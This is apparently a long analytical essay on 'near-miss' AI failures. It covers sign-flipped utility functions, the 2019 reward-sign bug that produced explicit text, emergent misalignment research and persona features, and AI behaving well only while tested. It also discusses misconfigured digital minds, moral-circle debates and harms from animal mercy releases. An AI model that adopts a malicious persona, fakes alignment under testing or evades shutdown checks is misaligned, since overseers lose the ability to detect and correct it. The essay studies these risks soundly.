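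Preventing the error can be enough in some cases. People trust a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17, although it is one minus sign away from giving −34. Yudkowsky thinks that preventing errors is probably the best we can do about ordinary extinction, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. But he thinks designers can and should stay away from all designs that risk fates worse than death, even if the chance of an error is tiny. There are few such designs, because an AI has to single out particular terrible outcomes to bring them about, and most simple goals would merely kill us.

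The principle also covers extortion, which can happen even if the AI's goal is exactly V. Suppose another agent uses a threat to get something from an AI that maximizes V. The most effective threat is to bring about whatever V ranks lowest. If the AI tends to give in to threats, others have a reason to make them, and some may carry them out. Here too, an extorter would have no reason to threaten insects unless somebody had taught the AI to care about them.

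An apparently easy fix is to give the AI a decoy by changing its utility function from V to U = V + W. Under W, the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a certain long, arbitrary number written on it. Suppose each unit of resources spent on torment lowers V by 1, while each unit spent on these papers lowers W by 1,000. If the sign of U is reversed, the AI gains 1,000 points per unit by making papers and only 1 by tormenting people, so it covers the universe in paper. This is no worse than a universe covered in paperclips. An extorter would likewise threaten to print the number instead of tormenting people.

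Yudkowsky himself explains why the decoy would fail. The AI would see that the only reason anyone would ever write that number on a piece of paper is that its own utility function treats doing so as a catastrophe. The surest way to prevent the catastrophe is therefore to leave W out of any successor it builds. In his terms, U is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with this utility function would want to change it. The successor would have V alone, so a single flipped sign would again lead to disaster.

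He suggests amending the decoy so that W refers to an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway in the history of the universe. Deleting W wouldn't stop the event from happening, so the AI has a reason to keep W and prevent the event. Designers would have to choose the weight of W carefully, because if it were too high, the AI would spend everything on preventing the event and neglect V. The event should also be easy to prevent, so that the AI spends little effort on it.

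In 2020, someone in an online discussion raised an objection that applies to both versions: the error might reverse V and leave W alone. The AI would then maximize −V + W. In the example above, it would gain 1 point per unit of torment and lose 1,000 per unit of paper, so it would avoid the papers and torment people. The decoy protects against a minus sign in front of the whole formula, but nobody can be sure the error would occur there.

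The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested multiplying instead of adding. Let V run from 0 for the worst world to 1 for the best, and let X be something trivial that the AI can set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch. The AI maximizes X × V, so it sets the switch to 1 and makes the best world, for a score of 1. If an error makes it minimize X × V, it sets the switch to −1 and still makes the best world, for a score of −1. A minus sign on V alone has the same effect, because it reverses the whole product. But V is a long formula, and an error inside it could still do damage. If the error reverses the term for suffering, the AI will try to create suffering whichever way it sets the switch.

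Yudkowsky's deeper solution is for early AIs never to learn or represent complete human values, especially the parts that identify outcomes worse than death. He thinks whatever is enough to identify the best outcomes is also enough to identify the worst. He has in mind a "Task AGI", a very capable AI that carries out limited jobs for its operators and avoids affecting the world except in ways they have approved. It wouldn't need a description of the worst outcomes to avoid them. Reversing its goal couldn't direct it toward those outcomes, because it would lack the information to identify them.

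Two readers raised objections on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a copy of the same text on a website about AI alignment. One pointed out that an AI that can't tell death from fates worse than death would be indifferent between a catastrophe that kills everyone and one that torments everyone, and wouldn't let a severely ill person die even if she begged it to. The other found it hard to see how an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, since finding out whether someone values being free of pain requires comparing that with being in pain.

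Yudkowsky partly answers the second objection. People who label examples for an AI could give the same label, "bad", to death and to everything worse. The AI would learn to avoid all of these outcomes but not how to rank them. He admits that some error might still lead it to the true V. The answer has another drawback for an advocate who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering, since the AI would learn nothing about the distinction she cares about most.

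### A sign error in 2019

Language models can be reversed by accident, as happened at OpenAI. This isn't obvious, because they learn their behaviour from examples and ratings and don't contain a simple formula for V with a sign in front of it.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue short book excerpts in a cheerful tone. Human labelers chose the best of four continuations at a time, and a second model, the reward model, learned from their choices to score any text. The language model was then trained to maximize this score minus a penalty that grew as its writing drifted from the kind of text it had originally produced. The penalty was meant to keep the writing coherent and on topic.

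While tidying their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because a model rewarded for the opposite of "score minus penalty" gains by raising the penalty, and the easiest way to do that is to stop writing normal English. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Their description suggests that the penalty therefore changed sign twice, leaving it unchanged. The invented scores below show the effect on three kinds of text.

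| Text | Score | Penalty | Correct: score − penalty | Everything reversed | Penalty reversed a second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Obscene sentence | −5 | 1 | −6 | 6 | 4 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 30 | −31 | 31 | −29 |

The highest total goes to the cheerful sentence under the correct rule, to gibberish when everything is reversed, and to the obscene sentence under the double reversal.

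Ziegler and his colleagues had told the labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. They were asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggested letting any labeler stop a training run that had gone wrong, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

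The accident resembles the insect example on a small scale. The researchers gave the instruction about explicit text to keep such text out of the results, but it led the reversed model to produce it. Without that instruction, the model might have written gloomy fiction instead. The accident also shows that a reversed system can stay competent. In this case, a second error happened to protect the part of the training that kept the text fluent.

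However, the model was small and wrote only a couple of dozen words at a time. Nobody had tried to give it human values, and it reversed only one crude measure of what people like.

A reversal can also happen without a bug. *Unintentional Unalignment*, a 2024 paper on preference training, examines a method that trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one in each pair. The training widens the gap between their probabilities, but both responses can become less likely, and the model may shift toward one that means the opposite of the preferred response. This tends to happen when the two responses are very similar. For example, suppose both are polite refusals to help with a crime, and one is worded slightly better. As the model learns to avoid the worse refusal, it may refuse less in general and end up helping with the crime. The experiments found such a reversal in models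 being trained to refuse unsafe requests. Removing the pairs most likely to cause the problem prevented it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a stranger case. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a more recent OpenAI model, by giving it extra training on a small set of about 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The model then started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised dictators and recommended crimes (Nadaf, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). This effect, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, is called emergent misalignment.

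Another model scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. By that standard, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's team chose the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% is therefore a better guide to how often the model went wrong.

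*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls for the experiment. One model was trained on secure code, and another was trained on the same kind of insecure code in conversations where the user wanted it for teaching. Neither showed the same effect. So the insecure code can't be the whole explanation, and the model seems to respond to what the code implies about its writer's intentions.

The training examples contained no instruction to oppose human values. The model apparently generalized from "write bad code without telling the user" to something like "be evil". If a model stores good and evil characters close together, a small change might be enough to swap one for the other, much as a minus sign does in SignFlip.

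In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers in the voice of a comically evil character. Weakening it in misaligned models made malicious answers less common.

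Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from enormous amounts of text. When someone later trains it on bad advice, one way to make that advice more likely is to strengthen a character who would give it, but that character also does other things. For example, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car maintenance advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

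The effect also occurs without insecure code. Wang and colleagues produced it by training models on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance and other subjects, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than ridiculous ones. They also produced it by rewarding a model for wrong answers without showing it any examples. A reward is only a number, so it carries far less information than a written example. They took this as a sign that training can easily produce general misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents it.

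Later experiments support part of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature in one model produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after bad training. Weakening features in misaligned models cut the rate to as little as about 1%. To find out where the features came from, the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated them, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training a model on those stories didn't reliably make it misaligned, but training it on questions and answers that another AI had written from the same material did. An advocate therefore has little reason to fear that a few stories about cruelty will teach a model to be cruel, at least through this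 kind of training.

Nadaf found something similar with a different method. Before any bad training, he identified directions in a model's internal activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one. When he removed these directions throughout the bad training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions changed nothing, and adding the identified ones to an untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, he studied only one model, and removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the removal may have blocked more than general misalignment.

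His experiments also failed to reproduce the original contrast. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The effect of the implied intention showed up only in a much finer measurement of how the first training step changed the model.

Other results differ on how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports worse alignment after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested, but the two open models among them were also very large, so the results may be compatible. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once,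 but this depended largely on the length of the responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad effect as still contested. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises the existing explanations for depending too heavily on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that began with better alignment lost more of it during the insecure training. This correlation doesn't show that those models ended up less aligned than models that were never close to the target, which the near-miss argument requires. A model that starts with better alignment has more of it to lose. Schreiber and Goldstein also warn that the better-aligned models may simply have been more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

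None of this work, from the 2019 accident onward, shows a powerful system minimizing human values. The misaligned models answered most questions normally and said terrible things in the rest, but they weren't searching possible futures for the worst one. Fictional villains don't minimize V either, because they want money, obedience or revenge, and a universe of maximum suffering would give them none of these.

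In the insect example, a system that minimizes V torments insects as soon as V gives them enough weight, whereas a system that imitates villains would do so only if it had learned that villains torment insects. An advocate for insects might create that association by making cruelty to insects a familiar mark of a bad person, but this would require a large change in the culture. If reversal in trained systems mostly means imitating villains, values that few people hold are less exposed to it than SignFlip suggests.

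### Would anyone notice in time?

A system that does the opposite of everything its makers want should fail its first test. Engineers can protect a computer's memory against stray particles, and Tomasik suggests having teams write the utility function independently and compare results. A few dozen questions were enough to reveal the misaligned models, which were also easy to fix. When Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping the training on insecure code early often prevented misalignment, because models usually learned the task first.

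Many sign errors would also break a system instead of reversing its goal. Suppose a website puts the comments with the most votes first. If a programmer reverses the order, the most disliked comments go to the top. But if she only makes each upvote count as a downvote, the top comments will be ones that nobody has voted on. Similarly, if a sign error penalizes an AI for trying new strategies instead of rewarding it, the AI would probably never learn to do much.

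The 2019 accident is weak evidence against this. It shows that researchers can sleep through a reversal, but they had little reason to stay up for a model that wrote fiction, and they caught the error before anyone used the model. A team with a much more dangerous system would presumably watch it more closely.

A reversal after deployment is harder to dismiss, because testing before release can't catch an error introduced later. Suppose a system keeps learning while people use it, and reads their ratings from a database in which 1 means "good". If a programmer changes the database so that 1 means "bad" and forgets to update the system, it will start learning to do whatever people rate worst. Someone will probably notice, but a fast and powerful system might do a lot of damage first.

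A very capable AI might also recognize that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over. This could hide a reversal only if the AI could already deceive its makers when the reversal happened, because an earlier reversal would show up before the AI could conceal it. This is therefore most worrying late in training or after release.

Ordinary tests miss milder problems even without such cleverness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless, helpful examples. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, looked aligned on the standard questions whatever the proportion of insecure code. But when its instructions resembled those of a coding assistant, it gave misaligned answers, and more of them as the proportion of insecure code rose. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training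 examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. Looking inside a model may therefore reveal a problem that its answers don't show. The tests missed the first fault, which appeared only in some contexts, and the second, which hadn't yet affected the answers. They would be much more likely to catch a model that, in every context, did the opposite of what people wanted.

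The best check against a complete reversal is probably for operators to keep asking the running system to compare outcomes that nobody disagrees about, such as a child recovering from an illness and dying of it, and to shut the system down if the ranking changes. This would catch a sign error in front of the whole of V, unless the AI lied. But an error that reversed only the term for insects would pass, because the system would still prefer that the child recover. Somebody would have to think of adding a question about insects, and people who have only recently started caring about them may not have done so.

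## Checking for faulty execution of the stated value

An AI could answer all of these test questions correctly, including the ones about insects, and still unintentionally fill the universe with misery. In Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds case on Reducing Suffering, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as it can, and it tries to. But its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures it makes have abnormal brains and may have such severe mental illness that their lives are very bad.

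Tomasik doesn't say what the AI misunderstands. Suppose it has learned from videos that happy people talk fast, sleep little and make lots of plans. It designs a mind that does these things constantly, which feels like an endless panic attack, and then makes a trillion copies. Parents also misjudge what will make their children happy, but they make different mistakes with different children, while an AI that copies one design repeats the same mistake in every copy.

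The AI has a reason to check on its creatures and redesign them if it wants them to be happy in the ordinary sense and has only misunderstood how brains work. But if its goal defines happiness as talking fast and sleeping little, the creatures already meet that goal. A lasting disaster requires an error in the goal itself. As in SignFlip, the AI may know what people meant and not care.

The error also has to be the right size to produce misery. A very small one would leave the creatures slightly less happy than they could have been, while a very large one might lead the AI to make a galaxy of screens showing people laughing, which would feel nothing, like paperclips. The design has to be close enough to a working brain to feel something but far enough from a healthy one to feel awful. Nobody knows how many of the possible errors fall in that range, but it may not be narrow, since people with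 severe depression have brains much like everyone else's.

### How bad the suffering would be

Tomasik expects suffering to be vastly less dense in MisconfiguredMinds than in SignFlip, because in MisconfiguredMinds it is incidental. The AI there spends its resources on creating lives it believes are good, and those lives may in fact be good some of the time.

Less dense suffering can still matter more overall if it is much more likely. If MisconfiguredMinds contained a thousandth as much suffering as SignFlip but were ten thousand times as probable, it would contribute ten times as much to expected suffering. Tomasik gives no such figures. He says only that MisconfiguredMinds is perhaps slightly more realistic and that both cases are too simple.

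Such an AI can avoid only the agonies it recognizes. If its mistaken idea of happiness includes the panic its creatures feel, a rule against causing terrible suffering won't stop it from making more of those creatures. So an advocate who cares most about extreme suffering may be too easily reassured by Tomasik's suggestion that the AI would know to avoid the worst agonies.

Low density is more reassuring to an advocate who also counts happiness. In the comments on *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion*, a 2018 essay by the animal advocate Jacy Reese Anthis, one reader doubted that by-products of civilization could matter nearly as much as a deliberate effort to fill the universe with pleasure or pain. In MisconfiguredMinds, the AI would create happiness deliberately and suffering as a by-product. Suppose a mind scores +100 if the AI gets the design right and −10 if it gets it wrong. A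 classical utilitarian would then see a net benefit unless the AI failed more than about 91% of the time, whereas a negative utilitarian would give the successes no value.

### A future full of cows

Animal advocates could change what kind of minds such an AI makes. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion. If the computation needed to simulate a brain is proportional to its number of neurons, the AI could simulate about 28 cows with the computation needed for one human. Tomasik points out that many animal advocates value a cow at more than 1/28 of a human. By their standards, a universe of simulated cows would contain more sentience than a universe of simulated humans, and more suffering if the AI made the minds incorrectly.

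As an illustration, suppose an advocate values a cow at 0.2 of a human. With the resources needed to make one human, the AI can make cows with 85/3 × 0.2, or about 5.7, humans' worth of sentience. If her campaign persuades humanity to adopt this weight and the AI learns it, the AI has a reason to make cows instead of people. If all the cows are miserable, the outcome is about 5.7 times as bad by her standards as a universe of equally miserable humans.

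But if the AI builds the cows correctly, the outcome is 5.7 times as good. Suppose the resources for one human produce +5 if the design is right and −5 if it is wrong. The same resources spent on cows produce about +28 or −28. If the AI has a 60% chance of getting the design right, the expected value is +1 for humans and about +5.7 for cows. If the chance is 40%, it is −1 and about −5.7. The campaign increases both the possible gain and the possible loss, but whether the expected value is positive still depends on the AI's chance of getting the design right.

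This assumes that the AI is as good at making happy cows as it is at making happy humans, but it may well be worse. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has proposed that AI should learn people's preferences partly from their feedback, and another commenter on Anthis's essay noted that such feedback is much harder to get from animals. If the AI has a 60% chance of success with humans but only 40% with cows, the campaign changes the expected value from +1 to about −5.7. But a contented cow may need less than a contented human does, which would make her easier to design.

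The neuron count is also a weak measure of the computing power needed to simulate a brain. Tomasik calls his calculation crude and says that this might depend more on the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons), its total mass or something else. A cow's brain weighs roughly a third as much as a human's. If the computing power needed were proportional to mass, the AI could simulate only about three cows in place of one human, and at a weight of 0.2 each they would count as 0.6 of a human. An AI with the advocate's values would then keep making humans, and her campaign would have changed nothing.

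The number of neurons a cow has also doesn't determine how much it matters. If the advocate thought, as some people do, that moral weight was proportional to neurons, she would value a cow at 3/85 of a human. Twenty-eight cows would then be worth one human, and she would not care which the AI made. The example works only if an animal has more moral weight than a human per unit of resources needed to make it.

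### Minds that run on computers

An AI that maximized happiness probably wouldn't choose cows, because it could design minds that needed fewer resources and had only the features its goal rewarded. Tomasik extends his argument to campaigns against "substratism", discrimination against minds because of what they are made of. If people believe that only living brains can matter, the AI has to make bodies that need food, air and space, which limits how many the universe can hold. If campaigners persuade people that computer minds matter too, the AI can make far more minds, and a design error affects all of them.

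Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, cite an estimate that humanity's population could reach 10<sup>38</sup> if it spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. They add that the same resources could support many more minds if those minds were simpler than ours and used less energy. For example, minds that needed a thousandth of the energy could number 10<sup>41</sup>.

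Digital minds might matter long before anyone reaches another galaxy. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that someone would create one by 2050. The median estimates also suggest that, if the first one appeared by 2040, the total welfare capacity of such minds (roughly, how much good or bad their lives could contain) could match that of a billion humans within five years.

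They disagreed on whether these lives would be good, but leaned slightly towards yes, because designers might deliberately give digital minds good lives and the minds might be able to modify themselves. Those who expected bad lives mentioned mistreatment, suffering during training and designers who ignored welfare. Caviola and Saad caution that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important, and none of their respondents could check a guess against a real case.

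The bad outcomes on this list mostly come from caring too little. MisconfiguredMinds describes another danger, in which people care enough to create minds for the minds' own sake but get the design wrong. Which danger is greater depends partly on why digital minds are created, and the respondents were split on whether people would create them deliberately or as by-products of other work. If a company accidentally makes its accounting software sentient, wider concern for software would not have changed that, and mainly affects how people treat the software afterwards. But if people create minds to fill the world with happiness, wider concern may be the reason those minds exist.

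It isn't clear that anyone in power would want to fill the universe with happy digital minds. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* recommends research on AI consciousness so that people consider the interests of morally important AIs when they make momentous decisions. But 80,000 Hours finds it hard to imagine world leaders filling the universe with such minds because AI advisers told them to. Leaders who refused would avoid MisconfiguredMinds, but they would also lose an enormous amount of happiness if the minds would have come out right.

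As Tomasik suggests, an AI with a distorted idea of sentience might make few sentient beings anyway. Suppose the AI counts any program that prints "I am happy" as a happy mind. The simplest program that does this feels nothing, so the AI would fill the universe with printed text and nobody would suffer. A campaign that taught people to believe whatever a computer said about its feelings could push an AI towards this error. By the campaigners' own values, the result would be a terrible waste, but no worse than a universe full of paperclips.

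The AI might also weigh preferences wrongly, even if its makers only want it to be fair. There are about 8 billion humans and more than 100 billion domestic animals, mostly chickens and fish. If an AI tried to satisfy preferences and gave every individual an equal vote, the animals would have more than 90% of the votes. A commenter on *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion* warned that such an AI could be dangerous to humans. Digital minds would make the problem harder because they can copy themselves. A program that made a trillion copies of itself would outvote all humans and domestic animals combined.

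### The dispute over widening the moral circle

In his 2018 essay, Anthis tentatively prioritises widening the moral circle over AI alignment to improve the far future. He co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how to widen it. He expects powerful beings to keep using weaker ones for labour, experiments and entertainment, as humans now use animals. Some of these weaker beings may be small or strange minds without faces, such as a program that mines asteroids, and he thinks there is a significant chance that nobody will care about them. Their suffering might be useful to their owners, because punishment can motivate workers better than reward.

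Anthis also argues that changing values can make a larger difference than preventing extinction. Suppose the best future is worth +100, the worst −100 and extinction 0. Preventing extinction can gain at most 100, but replacing the worst future with the best gains 200. He puts little weight on this argument because a factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties. He relies more on his view that the future's expected value is close to zero, which makes preventing extinction less important, and on how few people work on widening the moral circle. He thinks the best argument against his position is that technical research tends to be easier than changing society.

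Anthis worries about minds outside the moral circle, but the creatures in MisconfiguredMinds are inside it. An advocate has to compare the two cases. Suppose a society with a narrow circle makes a trillion digital workers, and 500 billion of them are miserable. A society with a wide circle makes ten trillion minds for their own sake. If it gets 1% of them wrong, 100 billion are miserable, far fewer than in the first society. If it gets 10% wrong, a trillion are miserable, and a negative utilitarian would prefer the narrow circle. A classical utilitarian would probably still prefer the wide one, because nine trillion minds are happy.

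Replying to Anthis's essay *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion*, Gregory Lewis argued that a wide moral circle may be neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to go well. Designers who don't care about animals might still build an AI that learns better values than theirs, while those who do care might be selfish, caught in an arms race or naive about population ethics (the ethics of how many beings should exist). He compared Anthis's position to a doctrine of immaculate conception, in which only people free from sin can create an AI that doesn't sin.

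If Lewis is right, widening the moral circle makes less difference than Anthis hopes and is less likely to result in MisconfiguredMinds. Lewis still thought that, other things being equal, designers less prejudiced against other species would build a better AI. Vinding (2018), in *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, gives a reason to doubt even this. Many people who care about a kind of being want more of those beings to exist, at least if their lives meet some standard. That standard may be low, or people may misjudge whether a life meets it.

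Some classical utilitarians, for example, include farmed animals in their moral circle but think it is good to breed and eat them if their lives contain more happiness than suffering. A few even think that most lives on factory farms might meet this condition. Anthis and Paez presume that people who cared more about animals would stop exploiting them, but Vinding's example shows how someone could care about animals and still exploit them. It doesn't show that many people would, since most people who defend factory farms probably aren't considering whether the animals are happy.

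A rule that requires a great deal of happiness in return for suffering could still allow a vast amount of suffering. Vinding considers a rule that allows one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness. Suppose 10<sup>30</sup> beings live a hundred years each, for a total of 10<sup>32</sup> years. Ten years is about 3,650 days, so the rule allows roughly 10<sup>32</sup>/3,650 years of the worst suffering, which is more than 10<sup>28</sup>. Even if the rule required 10<sup>15</sup> times as much happiness per day of suffering, it would still allow more than ten trillion years. These are the amounts the rule would permit, which could be far more than anyone would cause.

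A classical utilitarian could see an excellent future in the same calculation, since nearly all of the 10<sup>32</sup> years are blissful. Vinding observes in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2022) that people's priorities depend a great deal on whether they think the absence of sentience is bad, neutral or as good as can be. Someone who thinks an empty galaxy is a tragedy will want it filled and will accept some risk that the minds come out wrong, while someone who doesn't mind an empty galaxy has much less reason to accept that risk. Both may include every sentient being in their moral circles.

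Vinding considers widening the circle quite beneficial in expectation, though he sees a low but significant probability that a narrower circle would mean less suffering for the beings left out of it, because people would be less inclined to bring them into existence. He thinks widening the circle is a less reliable way to reduce extreme suffering than promoting concern for suffering itself, and he would rather do both.

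The EA Forum post *Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area*, by a utilitarian who gives extra weight to suffering, argues that people who value creating life have more children than people who don't, so values that favour large populations will tend to win in the long run. People with wide moral circles will therefore probably want to create many sentient beings, and those who think that creating them is wrong may want to make moral circles narrower. But if natural selection favours people who create more life, the future population will be large however wide moral circles are, and narrowing them would leave just as many beings with less protection.

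Anthis and Paez discuss a different danger of widening the circle too far. If a society shares its resources with beings that don't matter morally, it has less left for those that do. They answer that people have far more often excluded beings that mattered than included ones that didn't. This is a fair reply to that worry, but it doesn't address MisconfiguredMinds, where the new members of the circle do matter and suffer because somebody made them badly.

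Another passage in Anthis and Paez's paper fits the near-miss problem better. They imagine a choice about whether to create a new world, with a 99% chance that every life in it is better than any human life so far and a 1% chance that every life is worse than being burned alive. They suggest that many people would refuse once they vividly pictured the bad outcome. They use the example to argue that preventing terrible futures is urgent, and they recommend widening the circle to prevent them. But anyone who would refuse the gamble should also ask whether widening the circle makes people more willing to take it.

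Caring about beings and creating them are separate in principle. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, notes that humans are also widening the moral circle in a more practical way, by creating new beings that do or might have moral standing. A society could care about digital minds but refuse to make them until it knew how to give them good lives. When Caviola and Saad asked about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, opinions were mixed but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents worried that a ban would delay work on making such minds safe and that people might then create the first ones later, when more was at stake.

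## Learning from human cases in which concern did harm

Near misses can also happen between people, and Tomasik gives several examples on Reducing Suffering to show that the idea isn't pure speculation. His general definition requires that a goal change slightly as it passes from one agent to another, and that the result be worse than if the first agent had said nothing. A story can resemble a near miss without meeting both conditions.

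### Wild animals and wilderness

Anthony's convert Briana, who wanted forests cleared because she thought life in them was mostly misery, easily passes the second test. Tomasik remarks that Anthony would have had nothing to complain about if she had spent her time collecting stamps.

It is harder to say whether Anthony's goal changed when Briana learned it. She may have learned "care about animals" without any error and then disagreed with Anthony about a factual question, what life in a forest or a sea is like. Her view has some basis. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, and if the cod population is stable, only about two of her offspring live long enough to replace their parents. If the others can suffer before they die, short and bad lives may far outnumber long and good ones. Anthony could reply that most of the offspring die too early to feel anything.

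Suppose Anthony values forests only for the sake of the animals in them. He and Briana then have the same goal, and which of them serves it depends on whether the animals' lives are good or bad on average. Clearing a forest that would have supported a million lives loses a million points by both their values if an average life there is worth +1, and gains a million if it is worth −1. In the second case, the converts who protect forests do harm. Briana's campaign would horrify Anthony in both cases, but in the second he would be wrong about what his own values imply.

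Now suppose he thinks a forest is worth having even if most of the animals in it have bad lives. Briana has taken up his concern for animals but not his love of wilderness, and no discovery about cod would settle their disagreement. This version fits Tomasik's definition much better, because part of the goal really was lost when she took it up.

Baumann wants to reduce suffering, and his case for advocacy in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* assumes that better values lead to better actions. He finds this quite plausible, but mentions as a possible counterexample that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness. If most wild animals have miserable lives, an advocate who teaches people to care about animals may lead them to protect the places where most of the suffering happens.

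Anthony can therefore see a convert who clears a forest as a near miss and one who fences it off as a success, while Briana sees them the other way around. They can also disagree about a whole campaign. Suppose Anthony wins over a hundred conservationists for every person like Briana, and all of them are about equally effective. His campaign then goes very well by his standards but is a disaster by hers, even though it is the reason she cares about animals at all.

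### Buying animals in order to free them

Many Buddhists and Taoists release captive animals to earn merit, or good karma. Du, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *High risk of biological invasion from prayer animal release in China*, trace the earliest record of the practice to the *Liezi*, a Taoist book they date to the fifth century BCE. According to the Taipei Times (2023), people in the distant past bought animals on their way to slaughter and set them free. Some Tibetan herders still do. 凤凰网's *从乱象到规范* (2026), an article on Tibetan Buddhist practice, describes a yearly festival at Labrang Monastery in Gansu, where monks tie coloured ribbons on cattle, sheep and horses and let them go. Nobody shears, rides, sells or kills these animals afterwards.

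Buying a sheep to save it from slaughter helps that sheep, although the seller may use the money to raise another one. Problems arise when people want to free animals that nobody was going to kill. The Society for Conservation Biology's *Position on the Religious Practice of Releasing Captive Wildlife for Merit* describes the bird trade in Taiwan. A Buddhist organization places an order, hunters catch the birds, and wholesalers and shops pass them on. The organization frees them in a ceremony, and hunters wait nearby to catch them again.

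*Mercy release*, a report by the Environment & Animal Society of Taiwan (EAST), describes an investigation of 107 bird shops, nearly 60% of which sold animals for release. Customers who wanted more birds than a shop had in stock ordered them in advance, so that catchers could take more from the wild. Some catchers left their nets unattended for several days, and trapped birds died of heat, hunger, or struggling to escape.

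A bird that one person catches so that another can free it will at best end up where it started. Anyone who values birds' lives therefore doesn't need to know the exact death rate to conclude that this part of the trade does harm. The available figures are poor. Kadoorie Farm and Botanic Garden's *A Survey of the Prayer Bird Trade* (2011), a study of a market in Hong Kong, puts deaths after release at up to 75%. That figure seems to come from a single release of 28 tree sparrows in January 2005. Kadoorie Farm and Botanic Garden reports that five days later, 20 were dead at the site and another was dying. In a radio-tracking study cited in Buddhistdoor's *Rethinking Life Release*, 6 of 12 birds died within ten days. The Society for Conservation Biology repeats an estimate of 90% or more from an animal disease institute in Guangzhou, but Scientific American's *Buddhist Ceremonial Release of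 Captive Birds May Harm Wildlife* warns that no sure estimates exist.

More birds may die before the sale than after it. One of EAST's sources guessed that as many as ten died for each bird bought. If that guess is right, a temple that buys 100 birds causes up to 1,000 deaths before the ceremony and perhaps 50 after it.

The evidence about the size of the trade is better. Gilbert, Sokha and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the trade of wild birds for merit release in Phnom Penh*, monitored sales in the city for 13 months and estimated that traders there sold 688,675 birds a year. They counted 57 species, all native to Cambodia. They tested 415 birds for influenza A and found it in 43, so buyers who kissed the birds before releasing them were taking a risk. But they had no figures for deaths before or after release, and they say that the effect on wild populations is uncertain without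 those figures.

Released animals may also harm others if they survive. Du and colleagues found records of 9,912 releases between 1950 and 2021, nearly all of them in southern and eastern Asia. They also surveyed fish at nine release sites on the Pearl River and its tributaries in Guangdong, and at nine similar sites without releases. The release sites had an average of 9.4 non-native species, compared with 3.1 at the others. Allowing for other human activity reduced the difference to about three species. Birds may be less likely to become invasive. *Going Cheap*, a survey of Taiwanese pet shops, suggests that customers mostly free cheap species that are already native to the area.

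An ecologist may see the arrival of a new fish species in a river as harm in itself. Someone who cares about individual animals would want to know whether the new fish make life worse for the other fish, which a count of species doesn't measure.

### Whether the buyers changed the goal

Tomasik observes that mercy releases wouldn't exist if people didn't care about animals at all. Indifferent people would leave the sparrows in their trees, so the result is worse than if advocates had said nothing, at least for wild birds that hunters catch to order. What went wrong is harder to explain, because buyers may fail in different ways.

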